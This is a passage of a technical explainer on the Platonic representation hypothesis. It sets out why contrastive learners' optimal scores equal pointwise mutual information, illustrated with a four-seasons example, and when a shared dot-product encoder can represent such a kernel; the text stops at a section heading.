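# Pointwise mutual information as the endpoint of representational convergence

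## The claim and the ideas it uses

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that neural networks trained on different data and modalities, with different objectives, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If it is true, a network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text will come to represent the same pairs of things as similar, because the photographs and the text come from the same world.

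Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed pointwise mutual information as the endpoint of representational convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only through the shadows it casts on a wall. In the analogy, training data are the shadows. They spend most of the paper arguing that convergence is under way and give three reasons for it. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

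These pressures could make networks alike without determining what they have in common. An earlier conjecture, the "Anna Karenina scenario" of Bansal and colleagues (2021), is only that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the statistics of the reality behind the data.

Huh and colleagues give "a statistical model of reality" an exact meaning through a narrower, mathematical claim about contrastive learners. These are networks trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not. In an idealized world, certain contrastive learners all reach the same table of similarities, whichever sense their data comes from. Each entry in the table is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two underlying events, which measures how much more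 often the two occur together than they would by chance. The paper summarizes this as a rule for learning: "find an embedding in which similarity equals PMI".

The paper presents the result as "just one concrete candidate" for the endpoint and adds that other modelling assumptions could lead to other candidates. On their project page, Huh and colleagues likewise call the analysis a "starting point for a fuller theory". The hypothesis could be true even if the PMI claim is false, because networks might converge on some shared model of reality that is not a table of PMIs. The mathematics might also be correct for the idealized world even if real networks do not converge.

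### Events, observations and kernels

The idealized world is a sequence of discrete events, z₁ to z_T, with an unknown joint probability distribution. Each event is a state of this world that causes the observations. Huh and colleagues also allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations.

An observation is what one sense or medium records of an event, such as an image, a sound, a force or a word. In the idealized world, each medium gives every event exactly one observation, and every observation belongs to exactly one event, so the function from events to observations is deterministic and bijective. Real senses do not meet this condition. The paper gives the example of touch, which conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

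A world whose only events are the four seasons illustrates the definitions. Its image medium is four photographs, one for each season, and its text medium is the four words "winter", "spring", "summer" and "autumn". Each photograph could belong to only one season, and each season has only one name.

An encoder is a learned function that turns an observation into a vector, which is a list of numbers. One encoder might turn the photograph of winter into a list of 500 numbers while another turns the word "winter" into a list of 1,000. We can't usefully compare these lists entry by entry, because the encoders share no axes and may not have the same number of them. We can instead compare the encoders' kernels. A kernel is the table of similarities that an encoder gives to all pairs of inputs, where the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their vectors (multiply matching entries, then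 add up the products). Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their dot products. For the seasons, each encoder gives a four-by-four table, and the entry for the photographs of winter and spring corresponds to the entry for the words "winter" and "spring". Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same when their kernels match on corresponding inputs, and the PMI claim uses "same" in this sense.

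### Co-occurrence and training pairs

What a contrastive learner takes from its data is which things turn up near each other. The co-occurrence distribution records this. For two events a and b,

P(a, b) ∝ Σ Pr(the event at time t is a, and the event at time t′ is b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of times t and t′ that lie no more than a fixed window apart. The sign ∝ means that a final rescaling makes the entries add up to 1. Huh and colleagues define the distribution for a sequence in time and note that the same analysis would work for events laid out in space. Observations have a co-occurrence distribution of their own, with the same formula: how often two photographs, or two words, fall within one window.

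The distribution is symmetric, P(a, b) = P(b, a), because the window extends equally far backwards and forwards. Summing P(a, b) over every b gives P(a), the probability of a on its own.

In the world of seasons, each season has probability 0.25. The seasons form a ring, so each has two neighbours and one opposite. The joint probability is 0.13 for a season with itself, 0.05 for a season with a given neighbour, and 0.02 for a season with its opposite. These figures are invented, but each season's joint probabilities add up to its own probability: 0.13 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.25. So if one member of a pair is winter, the other is winter 52 per cent of the time, spring 20 per cent, autumn 20 per cent and summer 8 per cent.

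Training uses positive and negative pairs. The training procedure draws positive pairs from the co-occurrence distribution, so their members occurred near each other. It draws each member of a negative pair independently, regardless of when it occurred. Every ordered combination of seasons therefore has probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent, among negative pairs. Among positive pairs, winter with winter makes up 13 per cent and winter with summer makes up 2 per cent.

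The learner uses a critic, a function that scores how likely a pair is to be positive. In the learners that Huh and colleagues analyse, the critic is the dot product of the two vectors that a single encoder produces, and training adjusts the encoder until these scores separate positive from negative pairs as well as possible. Huh and colleagues count SimCLR, for images, and SimCSE, for sentences, among these learners. The data don't label the seasons or state that spring follows winter, so anything the encoder captures of the ring has to come from how often each pair occurs.

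### Pointwise mutual information

The PMI of two events compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

With natural logarithms, the seasons give three values.

| Pair | Probability together | Probability if independent | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A season with itself | 0.13 | 0.0625 | 2.08 | 0.73 |
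| Neighbours (winter, spring) | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Opposites (winter, summer) | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 0.32 | −1.14 |

The PMI kernel is the table of these values for all pairs. Its row for winter, with the seasons in calendar order, is 0.73, −0.22, −1.14, −0.22, and the other rows are the same sequence shifted cyclically. Every entry for two different seasons is negative, so only the sizes of these negative values show the order of the seasons. Language researchers often set negative PMIs to zero, which here would make winter equally unlike the other three seasons and erase their cyclic order.

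The quantity is much older than neural networks. Robert Fano defined it in his 1961 textbook *Transmission of Information* under the name "mutual information", and Church and Hanks (1990) took it from his book to study word meaning in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Williams (2022) traced it further back in an addendum to *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*. I. J. Good called it the "association factor" in 1956, P. M. Woodward discussed it in 1953, and John Maynard Keynes used the ratio without the logarithm in 1921, calling it the "coefficient of dependence".

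Church and Hanks wanted a cheaper way to find associated words than asking thousands of people what "doctor" brings to mind. In one of their examples, a corpus of 7.3 million words, "set" appears about 250 times per million words and "off" about 556 times per million, while the phrasal verb "set off" appears nearly 70 times in the whole corpus. That is about 69 times what chance predicts, which gives a PMI of 4.2 with natural logarithms, or 6.1 with the base-2 logarithms they used. They could rarely measure strongly negative values. If two words each appear ten times per million, chance predicts a joint probability of one in ten billion, and no corpus of their day was big enough to show that the true probability was lower. Anyone who estimates a PMI kernel from data faces the same difficulty, whereas in the idealized world the probabilities are given.

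Unlike Huh and colleagues, Church and Hanks took word order into account, counting how often one word came before another within five words. In 44 million words of news text, "doctors" preceded "nurses" 99 times and followed it 10 times. Dot products from a single encoder could not reproduce that asymmetry, since the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order. Church and Hanks also found that the width of the window determines which relations stand out. Narrow windows pick up fixed expressions such as "bread and butter", and wide ones pick up looser connections of meaning. The PMI of two events is therefore defined only for a given window. If the window in the world of seasons stretched over many years, every pair would approach its chance probability and every value in the kernel would approach zero.

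PMI also depends on how common the events are. Williams notes that it can never exceed −log P(a) or −log P(b). The maximum is log 4, or 1.39, for a season and 6.9 for an event of probability one in a thousand. In his example, two yes-or-no variables have a fixed odds ratio of 16, a measure of association that ignores how common each outcome is. As the probability of each event falls from 0.5 to 0.001, their PMI rises from 0.47 to 2.74. Two media that recorded the same associations but gave different weight to rare events would therefore have different PMI kernels. The idealized world excludes this by making the observations exactly as frequent as the events they record.

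Today "mutual information" means something else: the average of the PMI over all pairs, with each pair weighted by its joint probability. For the seasons it is

0.52 × 0.73 + 0.40 × (−0.22) + 0.08 × (−1.14) ≈ 0.20,

because a season meets itself in 52 per cent of positive pairs, a neighbour in 40 per cent and its opposite in 8 per cent. Mutual information is a single number for the whole distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two members of a pair are independent. PMI is a separate number for each pair, which is what a kernel needs.

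PMI and mutual information can move in opposite directions. Williams uses figures on smallpox from Sheffield, where 88 per cent of patients were vaccinated and 10 per cent died. He rescales them so that vaccination and death each have a probability of one half, keeping the odds ratio the same. The PMI of being unvaccinated and dying then falls from 1.59 to 0.49, while the mutual information between vaccination and survival rises from 0.07 to 0.21.

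### The three steps of the argument

The argument from contrastive training to the PMI of events has three steps, and each rests on its own assumption.

1. The best critic is a log density ratio. With unlimited data and a critic free to take any form, the score that minimizes the training loss is the logarithm of how much more probable a pair is among positive pairs than among negative ones, plus an offset that does not depend on the second member of the pair. The logarithm is the PMI of the two observations.

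2. A dot product can express that score. An encoder has to exist whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant for every pair at once. Some tables of numbers are not tables of dot products, so this needs a condition on the co-occurrence distribution, which Huh and colleagues describe as the world being smooth enough.

3. Bijective observation carries the result from observations to events. If each photograph stands for exactly one season, two photographs co-occur exactly as often as their seasons do, and their PMI is the PMI of the seasons. The same holds for words.

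The learner's similarity between photographs of winter and spring is −0.22 plus a constant. For the words "winter" and "spring" it is also −0.22 plus a constant, which may be different because each encoder has its own. Subtracting one of an encoder's similarities from another cancels the constant, so winter is closer to spring than to summer by 0.92 in both media.

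## Why a contrastive learner's best score is a log density ratio

A learner that separates positive pairs from negative ones does best when it gives each pair its true probability of being positive. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)), whose logarithm is the PMI. Huh and colleagues derive the result for two common losses, binary NCE and InfoNCE, allowing the critic g(a, b) to be any function that assigns a number to a pair. The best scores under the two losses have different offsets from the PMI because the losses present the pairs differently.

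### One pair at a time: binary NCE

Binary NCE comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen published in 2010. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Based Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) describes its original purpose as estimating an unknown probability density. A simple classifier learns to separate real data from artificial noise of known density. Its output gives the ratio of the data density to the noise density, and multiplying that ratio by the noise density recovers the data density. A contrastive learner estimates only the ratio, with positive pairs as the data and negative pairs as the noise.

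Let p_pos be the share of training pairs that are positive. The logistic function σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) converts a score g into a probability, and a score of 0 becomes a probability of one half. The loss is −log σ(g) for a positive pair and −log (1 − σ(g)) for a negative pair, averaged over the training pairs.

Consider one particular pair (a, b), and let q be the probability that it is positive when it turns up. Its average loss is

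−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log (1 − σ(g)).

The derivative of this expression with respect to g is σ(g) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = q. Solving for g gives g = log [q / (1 − q)], the log odds that the pair is positive. A critic that can take any form can satisfy this condition for every pair separately.

Bayes' rule supplies the odds. The pair turns up as a positive with probability p_pos P(a, b) and as a negative with probability (1 − p_pos) P(a) P(b). Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

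g(a, b) = PMI(a, b) + log [p_pos / (1 − p_pos)].

If training in the world of seasons uses five negatives for every positive, p_pos is 1/6 and the offset is log (1/5), or −1.61. Out of 60,000 training pairs, 10,000 are positive. Winter with winter appears about 1,300 times as a positive and 3,125 times as a negative, so the odds are 0.416 and the best score is −0.88, which is 0.73 − 1.61. Winter followed by summer appears 200 times as a positive and 3,125 times as a negative, so the odds are 0.064 and the best score is −2.75, which is −1.14 − 1.61. The two scores differ by 1.87, exactly as much as the two PMIs do. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the offset would be zero.

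The 3,125 negatives that pair winter with itself are not errors, because independent draws sometimes match.

The same result applies to a loss that engineers use at scale. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced SigLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions and classifies every image-caption pair as matching or not. The score is t times the dot product of the two vectors, plus b, where training adjusts the scale t and the bias b. *BiCLIP* (2026), which builds on SigLIP, gives the score in the same form.

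In a batch of n images, each image has one matching caption and n − 1 others, so the best score is PMI(image, caption) − log (n − 1). For a batch of 32,768, the offset is −10.4. Zhai and colleagues start b at −10 because otherwise the many negatives dominate the loss at first and cause large corrective steps. That starting value is close to the one at which the scaled dot product alone would equal the PMI. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) likewise interprets SigLIP, and the earlier image–text model CLIP, as estimators of density ratios. The PMI in these models is between an image and a caption and comes from two encoders trained on matched data, whereas the PMI kernel of Huh and colleagues compares two observations in the same medium.

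### One positive among several candidates: InfoNCE

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE and used it on speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. The learner receives one observation, the anchor a, together with N candidates. One candidate is a positive drawn from P(b | a), the distribution of what occurs near the anchor. The other N − 1 are negatives drawn from P(b). The critic scores each candidate against the anchor, and the loss is

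−log [ e^g(a, b₊) / Σ e^g(a, b_j) ],

where b₊ is the positive and the sum runs over all N candidates. The fraction is the probability that the learner gives to the correct candidate.

Bayes' rule again gives the ideal value of this probability. If candidate i is the positive, the probability of the whole set is P(b_i | a) multiplied by P(b_j) for each of the others. Dividing by the product of all N values of P(b_j), which is the same whichever candidate is the positive, leaves the ratio

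r_i = P(b_i | a) / P(b_i) = P(a, b_i) / (P(a) P(b_i)).

The probability that candidate i is the positive is therefore r_i divided by the sum of all the ratios. The critic g reproduces this probability if e^g is proportional to r, which means that g equals log r, the PMI, plus a constant.

Suppose that the anchor is winter and the candidates are winter, spring and summer. Their ratios are 2.08, 0.80 and 0.32, which add up to 3.20, so the ideal probabilities are 65, 25 and 10 per cent. Scores equal to the PMIs (0.73, −0.22 and −1.14) produce these probabilities. So do 5.73, 4.78 and 3.86, because adding 5 to every score multiplies each exponential and their sum by the same factor. InfoNCE never compares scores that belong to different anchors, so every anchor can have its own offset:

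g(a, b) = PMI(a, b) + c(a).

For a given anchor, the difference between two candidates' scores must equal the difference between their PMIs with that anchor.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, credit this form of the optimum to Ma and Collins (2018) and note that the critic does not have to learn how common the anchor is. For example, log P(a | b) is an optimal score because it equals PMI(a, b) + log P(a), and log P(a) depends only on the anchor. The score log P(b | a) would not be optimal, because the critic must correct for how common each candidate is.

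Separate offsets would be awkward for a kernel because they could make winter's similarity to spring differ from spring's similarity to winter. A single encoder with a dot-product critic rules this out because its scores are the same in either order. PMI is also symmetric, so c(a) = c(b) for every pair, leaving one constant. Image–text models such as CLIP have two encoders, but their loss applies the softmax twice, to choose a caption for each image and an image for each caption. If the same scores are optimal in both directions, the offset cannot depend on the image or the caption.

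In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues removed the offset by changing the loss. In their version, some sets contain no positive, and "none of these" is a possible answer. A number ν > 0 sets how often a set has no positive, and it is added to the sum in the denominator. With ν = 1, the total in the winter example rises from 3.20 to 4.20, and "none of these" has a probability of 24 per cent. Adding 5 to every score would now push that probability close to zero, so the scores must equal the PMIs themselves. With one candidate this loss is binary NCE, and with ν = 0 and at least two candidates it is InfoNCE.

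The offset matters when comparing scores across anchors. Ryu and colleagues predicted which proteins interact by checking whether the estimated PMI of a pair exceeded a threshold. Ordinary InfoNCE could not do this, since each protein might have a different offset. Their corrected version scored 0.80 for kinases and their targets and 0.97 for ligands and receptors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correction did not improve image representations. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and then fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier's accuracy was 65.98 per cent with InfoNCE and 65.74 per cent with the corrected loss. They suggest that the offset was either nearly constant already or irrelevant to the quality of the features, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

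### Temperature and the number of negatives

Most implementations of InfoNCE divide each score by a temperature τ before taking the exponential. The ideal probabilities stay the same, so g(a, b)/τ must equal PMI(a, b) plus an offset, and the score g(a, b) is τ times the PMI, plus an offset. At τ = 0.1, winter is closer to spring than to summer by 0.092 instead of 0.92. Even in the idealized world, two learners with different temperatures therefore have kernels that differ by a constant factor. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds up to an offset and a scale. The scale does not affect the order of each item's nearest neighbours or the centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similar two kernels are.

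The number of negatives has no effect on the InfoNCE optimum. Adding autumn to the three candidates for winter raises the sum of the ratios from 3.20 to 4.00, and the probabilities become 52, 20, 8 and 20 per cent. The earlier candidates' probabilities have all fallen, but winter is still 2.6 times as probable as spring, because a new candidate adds a term to the common denominator without changing the ratio between any two others. In binary NCE, extra negatives change p_pos and lower every score by the same amount.

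Batch size still matters in practice, because it sets how many negatives each positive is compared with. Zhai and colleagues found that SigLIP performed best with batches of about 32,000 image–text pairs, and the softmax loss with batches of 98,000. Both did worse with batches of 307,000. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Ryu and colleagues, binary NCE with one candidate at a time reached 61.69 per cent, about four points below InfoNCE. Since these losses all have the same ideal scores up to an offset, the differences must come from limited data, incomplete training or encoders that cannot express the ideal scores.

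### Mutual information as a bound and as a goal

Discussions of InfoNCE often combine three claims. The first is that the optimal critic equals the PMI up to an offset, which the derivation above establishes. The second is that the loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, which is the average PMI over positive pairs. The third goes furthest, and is that contrastive learning produces good representations because it maximizes mutual information.

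The bound is also a theorem. If L is the InfoNCE loss with N candidates, then

mutual information ≥ log N − L.

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the lower bound log N − L on mutual information, where N is the number of candidates and L is the contrastive loss. Their derivation used an approximation that replaces the density ratios of the negatives with their average, which is 1. Poole and colleagues gave the first proof without the approximation. Because the loss cannot be negative, the estimate log N − L cannot exceed log N, however strongly the two variables depend on each other. With 128 candidates, the cap is 4.85 nats.

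The estimate can fall well below the true mutual information even when the cap is above it. In the seasons example, the mutual information is 0.20 and the cap with two candidates is log 2, or 0.69, but an ideal critic gives an estimate of 0.095. Ryu and colleagues derived the general limit. In their example, the true value is 2 bits (base-2 units), and the estimate can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. Adding candidates brings the estimate closer to the true value but doesn't change the optimal critic. Poole and colleagues therefore note that small batches are enough to fit the critic, but measuring a large mutual information requires a large batch.

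Other lower bounds have a similar limit. McAllester and Stratos showed that a lower bound which holds with high confidence for every distribution can't exceed roughly the logarithm of the sample size. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, adds that estimators of this kind have high variance when the mutual information is large. Ryu and colleagues avoid the limit because their estimate isn't a bound. They learn the density ratio with a corrected loss, then average its logarithm over positive pairs. In tests with batches of 64 and true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits, their estimates were more accurate than those from the existing estimators. The choice of estimator affects only how accurately the average is measured, not which critic is optimal.

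The idea that maximizing mutual information makes representations good goes back at least to Ralph Linsker's "InfoMax" principle of 1988. Van den Oord and colleagues used it to motivate InfoNCE, arguing that an encoder that preserves the information two parts of a signal share should extract their common hidden causes. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, named their method Deep InfoMax, but reported that "structure matters" and that building in knowledge about locality improved the results.

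One objection to this account is that mutual information does not change when an invertible function transforms either variable. Lossless compression, for example, keeps all the information in an image, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed bits. If preserving information were the whole aim, the compressed file would be as good a representation as any.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested the account on handwritten digits. They cut each image into a top and a bottom half, trained an encoder for each half to raise an estimate of the mutual information between them, and used a linear classifier to identify the digit from the encoded top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half was right about 85 per cent of the time. They averaged their results over 20 runs.

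In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that were invertible by construction, so the true mutual information was constant and at its maximum. Training still raised both the estimated mutual information and the classifier's accuracy. They then trained another invertible encoder to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier became less accurate on the encoder's output than on raw pixels, even though the output preserved exactly as much information. When they used a network that could discard information and initialized it to copy its input almost perfectly, the network became steadily harder to invert during training as accuracy rose.

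Tschannen and colleagues also varied the critic. A small neural network that took both encoded halves as input gave a tighter bound than a bilinear critic, which is a dot product with a learned matrix between the two encodings. But features trained with the neural network critic barely beat the raw pixels, and the bilinear critic gave clearly better ones. Finally, they trained convolutional and fully connected encoders of similar size to the same value of the bound, either 2 or 4. The convolutional encoders were clearly more accurate, although the two architectures did equally well when trained directly on the digit labels.

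These results are strong evidence against mutual information as the explanation, at least for small networks and a linear test. They do not contradict the PMI derivation, which concerns the scores of individual pairs, and may even fit it. When the critic is a simple product, the encoder has to arrange its vectors so that their products approximate the PMI, and most invertible functions of the image would not do this. A flexible critic can compute the PMI from a badly arranged encoding, so training need not improve the encoder as much. Tschannen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They proposed one from metric learning, which trains networks to place related items closer together than unrelated ones, and showed that InfoNCE with a shared encoder and a dot product is equivalent to a known metric-learning loss.

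The derivation describes only the critic that minimizes the loss, so it establishes little about encoders before training reaches that optimum. The comparison of architectures shows this limit, since two encoders at the same value of the bound had learned features of different quality. The target values in that comparison, 2 and 4, are below the maximum possible with 128 candidates.

Ryu and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning works by expressing the PMI through dot products, not by estimating mutual information. But their results do not show that the score has to be the PMI. In the CIFAR-100 test, a loss whose optimal score is the density ratio without the logarithm reached 65.59 per cent, almost the same as InfoNCE.

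### What the derivations assume

Both derivations use exact probabilities, but a finite sample can misrepresent how often rare pairs occur, which is the problem Church and Hanks had with negative associations between words. Fifty positive pairs from the world of seasons have a 13 per cent chance of including no pair of winter and summer in either order. If that combination still occurs among the negatives, an unrestricted critic minimizes the loss on this sample by giving it a score of minus infinity instead of −1.14 plus an offset. In a large collection of photographs where no image appears twice, nearly every possible pair is missing from the positives. The encoder can give those pairs sensible scores only if it is limited in ways that make it treat similar images alike.

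A theorem by Ryu and colleagues explicitly states two other conditions. Some setting of the network's parameters must produce the true density ratio, and training must reach the global minimum of the loss. The theorem does not cover training that stops early or settles in a poorer solution.

Negatives must also come from the marginal distribution P(b), independently of the anchor. If they come from another distribution Q(b | a), the same application of Bayes' rule gives an optimal score of log [P(b | a) / Q(b | a)] plus an offset. Suppose that, for the anchor winter, half of the negatives are spring and the other three seasons share the rest equally. Spring's score becomes log (0.20 / 0.50) = −0.92 and summer's becomes log (0.08 / 0.167) = −0.73, so the ideal critic now scores summer as closer to winter than spring is.

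Such negatives are sometimes useful. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a linear classifier identified speech sounds with 64.6 per cent accuracy when the negatives came from a mixture of speakers, and 65.5 per cent when they came from the same speaker as the anchor. With same-speaker negatives, the speaker's voice can't help distinguish positives from negatives, so the optimal score measures association among the sounds of one speaker instead of the overall PMI. The bound on mutual information can also fail. When Tschannen and colleagues generated batches whose members depended on one another, the InfoNCE estimate exceeded the true value.

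Finally, the critic has to be free to take any form. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses the common case in which every vector has length 1 and the score is a dot product divided by the temperature. As the number of negatives grows, minimizing InfoNCE becomes equivalent to matching the distribution defined by the encoder's similarities to the true distribution of positives for each anchor. With a restricted encoder, the optimum is the best match that the encoder can produce, which equals the PMI only if the encoder can produce the full table of PMI scores.

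## When a dot product can equal pointwise mutual information

The optimal critic in both derivations can be any function of two inputs. A learner with one shared encoder is much more constrained, because it uses the same vector for "winter" to compute its scores with "spring", "summer" and itself. The PMI claim holds only if there are vectors whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant for all pairs. The constant must be the same for every anchor because PMI and dot products are both symmetric.

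### The test

Take any vectors v_a and any weights x_a, positive or negative. The weighted sum of the vectors is itself a vector, and its squared length is

Σ x_a x_b (v_a · v_b),

where the sum runs over all pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so a table of dot products must give a total of zero or more for every choice of weights. A symmetric table with this property is positive semi-definite.

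Conversely, any symmetric table that is positive semi-definite can be written as a table of dot products. An eigenvector of a table is a pattern of weights that the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. A symmetric table is positive semi-definite exactly when none of its eigenvalues is negative. Multiplying each eigenvector's entries by the square root of its eigenvalue then gives one coordinate of the encoding. Huh and colleagues therefore require the PMI kernel to become positive semi-definite when some constant C is added to every entry.

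The kernel of the four seasons has simple eigenvectors because the seasons follow a cyclic order. The last column gives a blurred version of the same world, in which each season has a joint probability of 0.10 with itself, 0.06 with each neighbour and 0.03 with its opposite.

| Weights on winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue, original seasons | Eigenvalue, blurred seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.85 | −0.35 |
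| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.04 | −0.18 |

Adding C to all sixteen entries raises the first eigenvalue by 4C and leaves the others unchanged, because the weights in each of the other patterns sum to zero. In the original world, any C of at least 0.213 is therefore enough. At C = 0.213, each season needs only three coordinates: winter is (0.967, 0, 0.099), spring is (0, 0.967, −0.099), summer is (−0.967, 0, 0.099) and autumn is (0, −0.967, −0.099). The dot product of winter and spring is −0.010, which is −0.223 + 0.213, and the other pairs work the same way.

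No constant makes an exact encoder possible in the blurred world, because the alternating pattern has a negative eigenvalue. With such an encoder, the vector for winter minus spring plus summer minus autumn would have a squared length of −0.73. For a ring of four equally common seasons, the alternating eigenvalue is non-negative only if the probability of a season with itself, times its probability with its opposite, is at least the square of its probability with a neighbour. The original seasons narrowly meet this condition (0.0026 against 0.0025), but the blurred ones do not (0.0030 against 0.0036).

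Bhatia and Jain (2018), in *Positivity properties of the matrix [(i+j)^{i+j}]*, give the general form of this condition. Assign a weight to each item, multiply each entry of a symmetric table by the weights of its row and column, and add up the results. They call the table conditionally positive definite if this total is zero or more whenever the weights add up to zero. Every PMI kernel that a shared encoder can represent must have this property. If the total is strictly positive for all such weights except all zeros, a large enough constant always exists.

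The simplest case puts a weight of 1 on one event and −1 on another. The condition then requires that the PMI of two events not exceed the average of their PMIs with themselves. In a world that alternates strictly between day and night, with a window that reaches one step either way, two thirds of day's partners are night, so day has a PMI of −0.41 with itself and 0.29 with night. No encoder can make day and night each more similar to the other than to itself. A smoother world or more frequent sampling helps. For example, recording this world every hour, with a window of an hour, would put most daytime observations next to other daytime observations and remove the problem.

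The blurred seasons instead fail because of the logarithm. Their table of plain ratios (1.60, 0.96 and 0.48) has eigenvalues of 4.00, 1.12, 1.12 and 0.16, so a shared encoder could represent the ratios exactly. That isn't possible for every table of ratios. The table for day and night, with entries of 0.67 and 1.33, has an eigenvalue of −0.67. By a theorem of Loewner, which Bhatia and Jain use, a table of logarithms is conditionally positive definite exactly when the table of ratios stays positive semi-definite after raising every entry to any positive power. For the blurred seasons, taking square roots already makes the alternating eigenvalue slightly negative.

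The positive semi-definite condition applies to learners that compare two inputs through the same encoder, as those in the PMI claim do. It does not apply to models with two encoders, such as CLIP, because a pattern with a negative eigenvalue can enter the two encodings with opposite signs and so contribute negatively to the dot product.

### When the loss fixes the constant

The condition and InfoNCE both allow any constant, but binary NCE fixes it at the log odds of drawing a positive pair. With five negatives for every positive, the best score for winter with itself is −0.88. A shared encoder cannot produce this score, because its score for any word with itself is a squared length, which cannot be negative. Positives would have to make up at least 55 per cent of the training pairs for the constant to reach 0.213.

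A learned bias, like the one in SigLIP, solves this problem by supplying the constant outside the dot product. Huh and colleagues' argument therefore applies to binary NCE only if there is such a bias or there are enough positive pairs. They do not mention this restriction.

### The smoothness condition of Huh and colleagues

In an appendix, Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough. They assume that the PMI of any two distinct events lies between log ρ_min and log ρ_min + δ, and that this whole range is at or below zero. Here ρ_min is the lowest co-occurrence ratio and δ is the spread of the PMIs. Let N be the number of events. The condition is that every event satisfies

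P(a | a) / P(a) ≥ e^(Nδ) ρ_min.

The proof relies on diagonal dominance. A symmetric table is positive semi-definite if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If every off-diagonal entry is zero or negative after adding C, this condition means that no row has a negative sum. Huh and colleagues choose the C that makes the smallest row sum zero, and the inequality guarantees that this C does not push any off-diagonal entry above zero.

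For the seasons, ρ_min is 0.32 and δ is log 2.5, so the bound is 2.5⁴ × 0.32 = 12.5. The actual ratio is 2.08, and it could not exceed 4 even if a season only ever occurred near itself. The original seasons have an exact encoding even though they fail the condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a season's probability of occurring with itself stayed at 0.13, the bound would allow winter to occur with spring at most 1.43 times as often as with summer. In the original world, winter occurs with spring 2.5 times as often as with summer.

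The factor e^(Nδ) makes the condition much harder to meet as the number of events grows. If 1,000 equally common events each recur half the time and otherwise co-occur about equally often with the others, an event's ratio is 500 with itself and about 0.5 with any other event. The condition then requires δ to be at most about log(1,000)/1,000, or 0.007. The ratios for pairs of distinct events could therefore differ by at most about 0.7 per cent, which leaves almost no structure to learn.

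The assumption that distinct events never occur together more often than chance is also restrictive. Church and Hanks's "set off", with a PMI of 4.2, violates it, as would almost any collocation. Smoother worlds can violate it too. If the events were days of the year and the window were a week, 3 May and 4 May would occur together far more often than chance. Huh and colleagues call their condition "somewhat strict" and present it as one example of how smoothness helps. The example shows that exact encodings exist in some worlds, but it gives little reason to expect one in a world with many events and varied associations.

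### Convergence without an exact fit

Huh and colleagues add that exact representation "is not necessary for convergence", and that their condition can probably be relaxed. They do not prove this, but the blurred seasons can be used to check it.

A learner that can't reach the PMI finds the closest match it can to the true distribution of each anchor's partners. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for InfoNCE with unlimited negatives, the closest match has the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

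An encoder with enough dimensions can express every positive semi-definite table. The average of two such tables is also positive semi-definite, and the loss is convex in the scores, so there is only one best table apart from the constant. A learner trained on photographs and one trained on words would both reach that table if their data had the same co-occurrence distribution. The reply is therefore right about convergence, at least for learners that share a loss and have enough dimensions.

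For the blurred seasons, the calculation places the four vectors at the corners of a square. Their dot products are 0.575 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.575 for opposites. The PMI falls by 0.51 between a season paired with itself and neighbours, then by 0.69 between neighbours and opposites, whereas the encoder makes both steps equal. The divergence is only 0.0009 nats and the order of the similarities is unchanged, but the learners no longer converge on the PMI kernel.

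The best table also depends on the loss. InfoNCE with only two candidates gives a square with dot products of 0.587 instead of 0.575. So does binary NCE with a learned bias and equal numbers of positives and negatives. In this symmetric world only the scale differs, but in a less regular one the best tables could differ in shape. Apart from the constant, the endpoint is independent of the number of negatives and the choice of loss only when an exact fit is possible.

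### Too few dimensions

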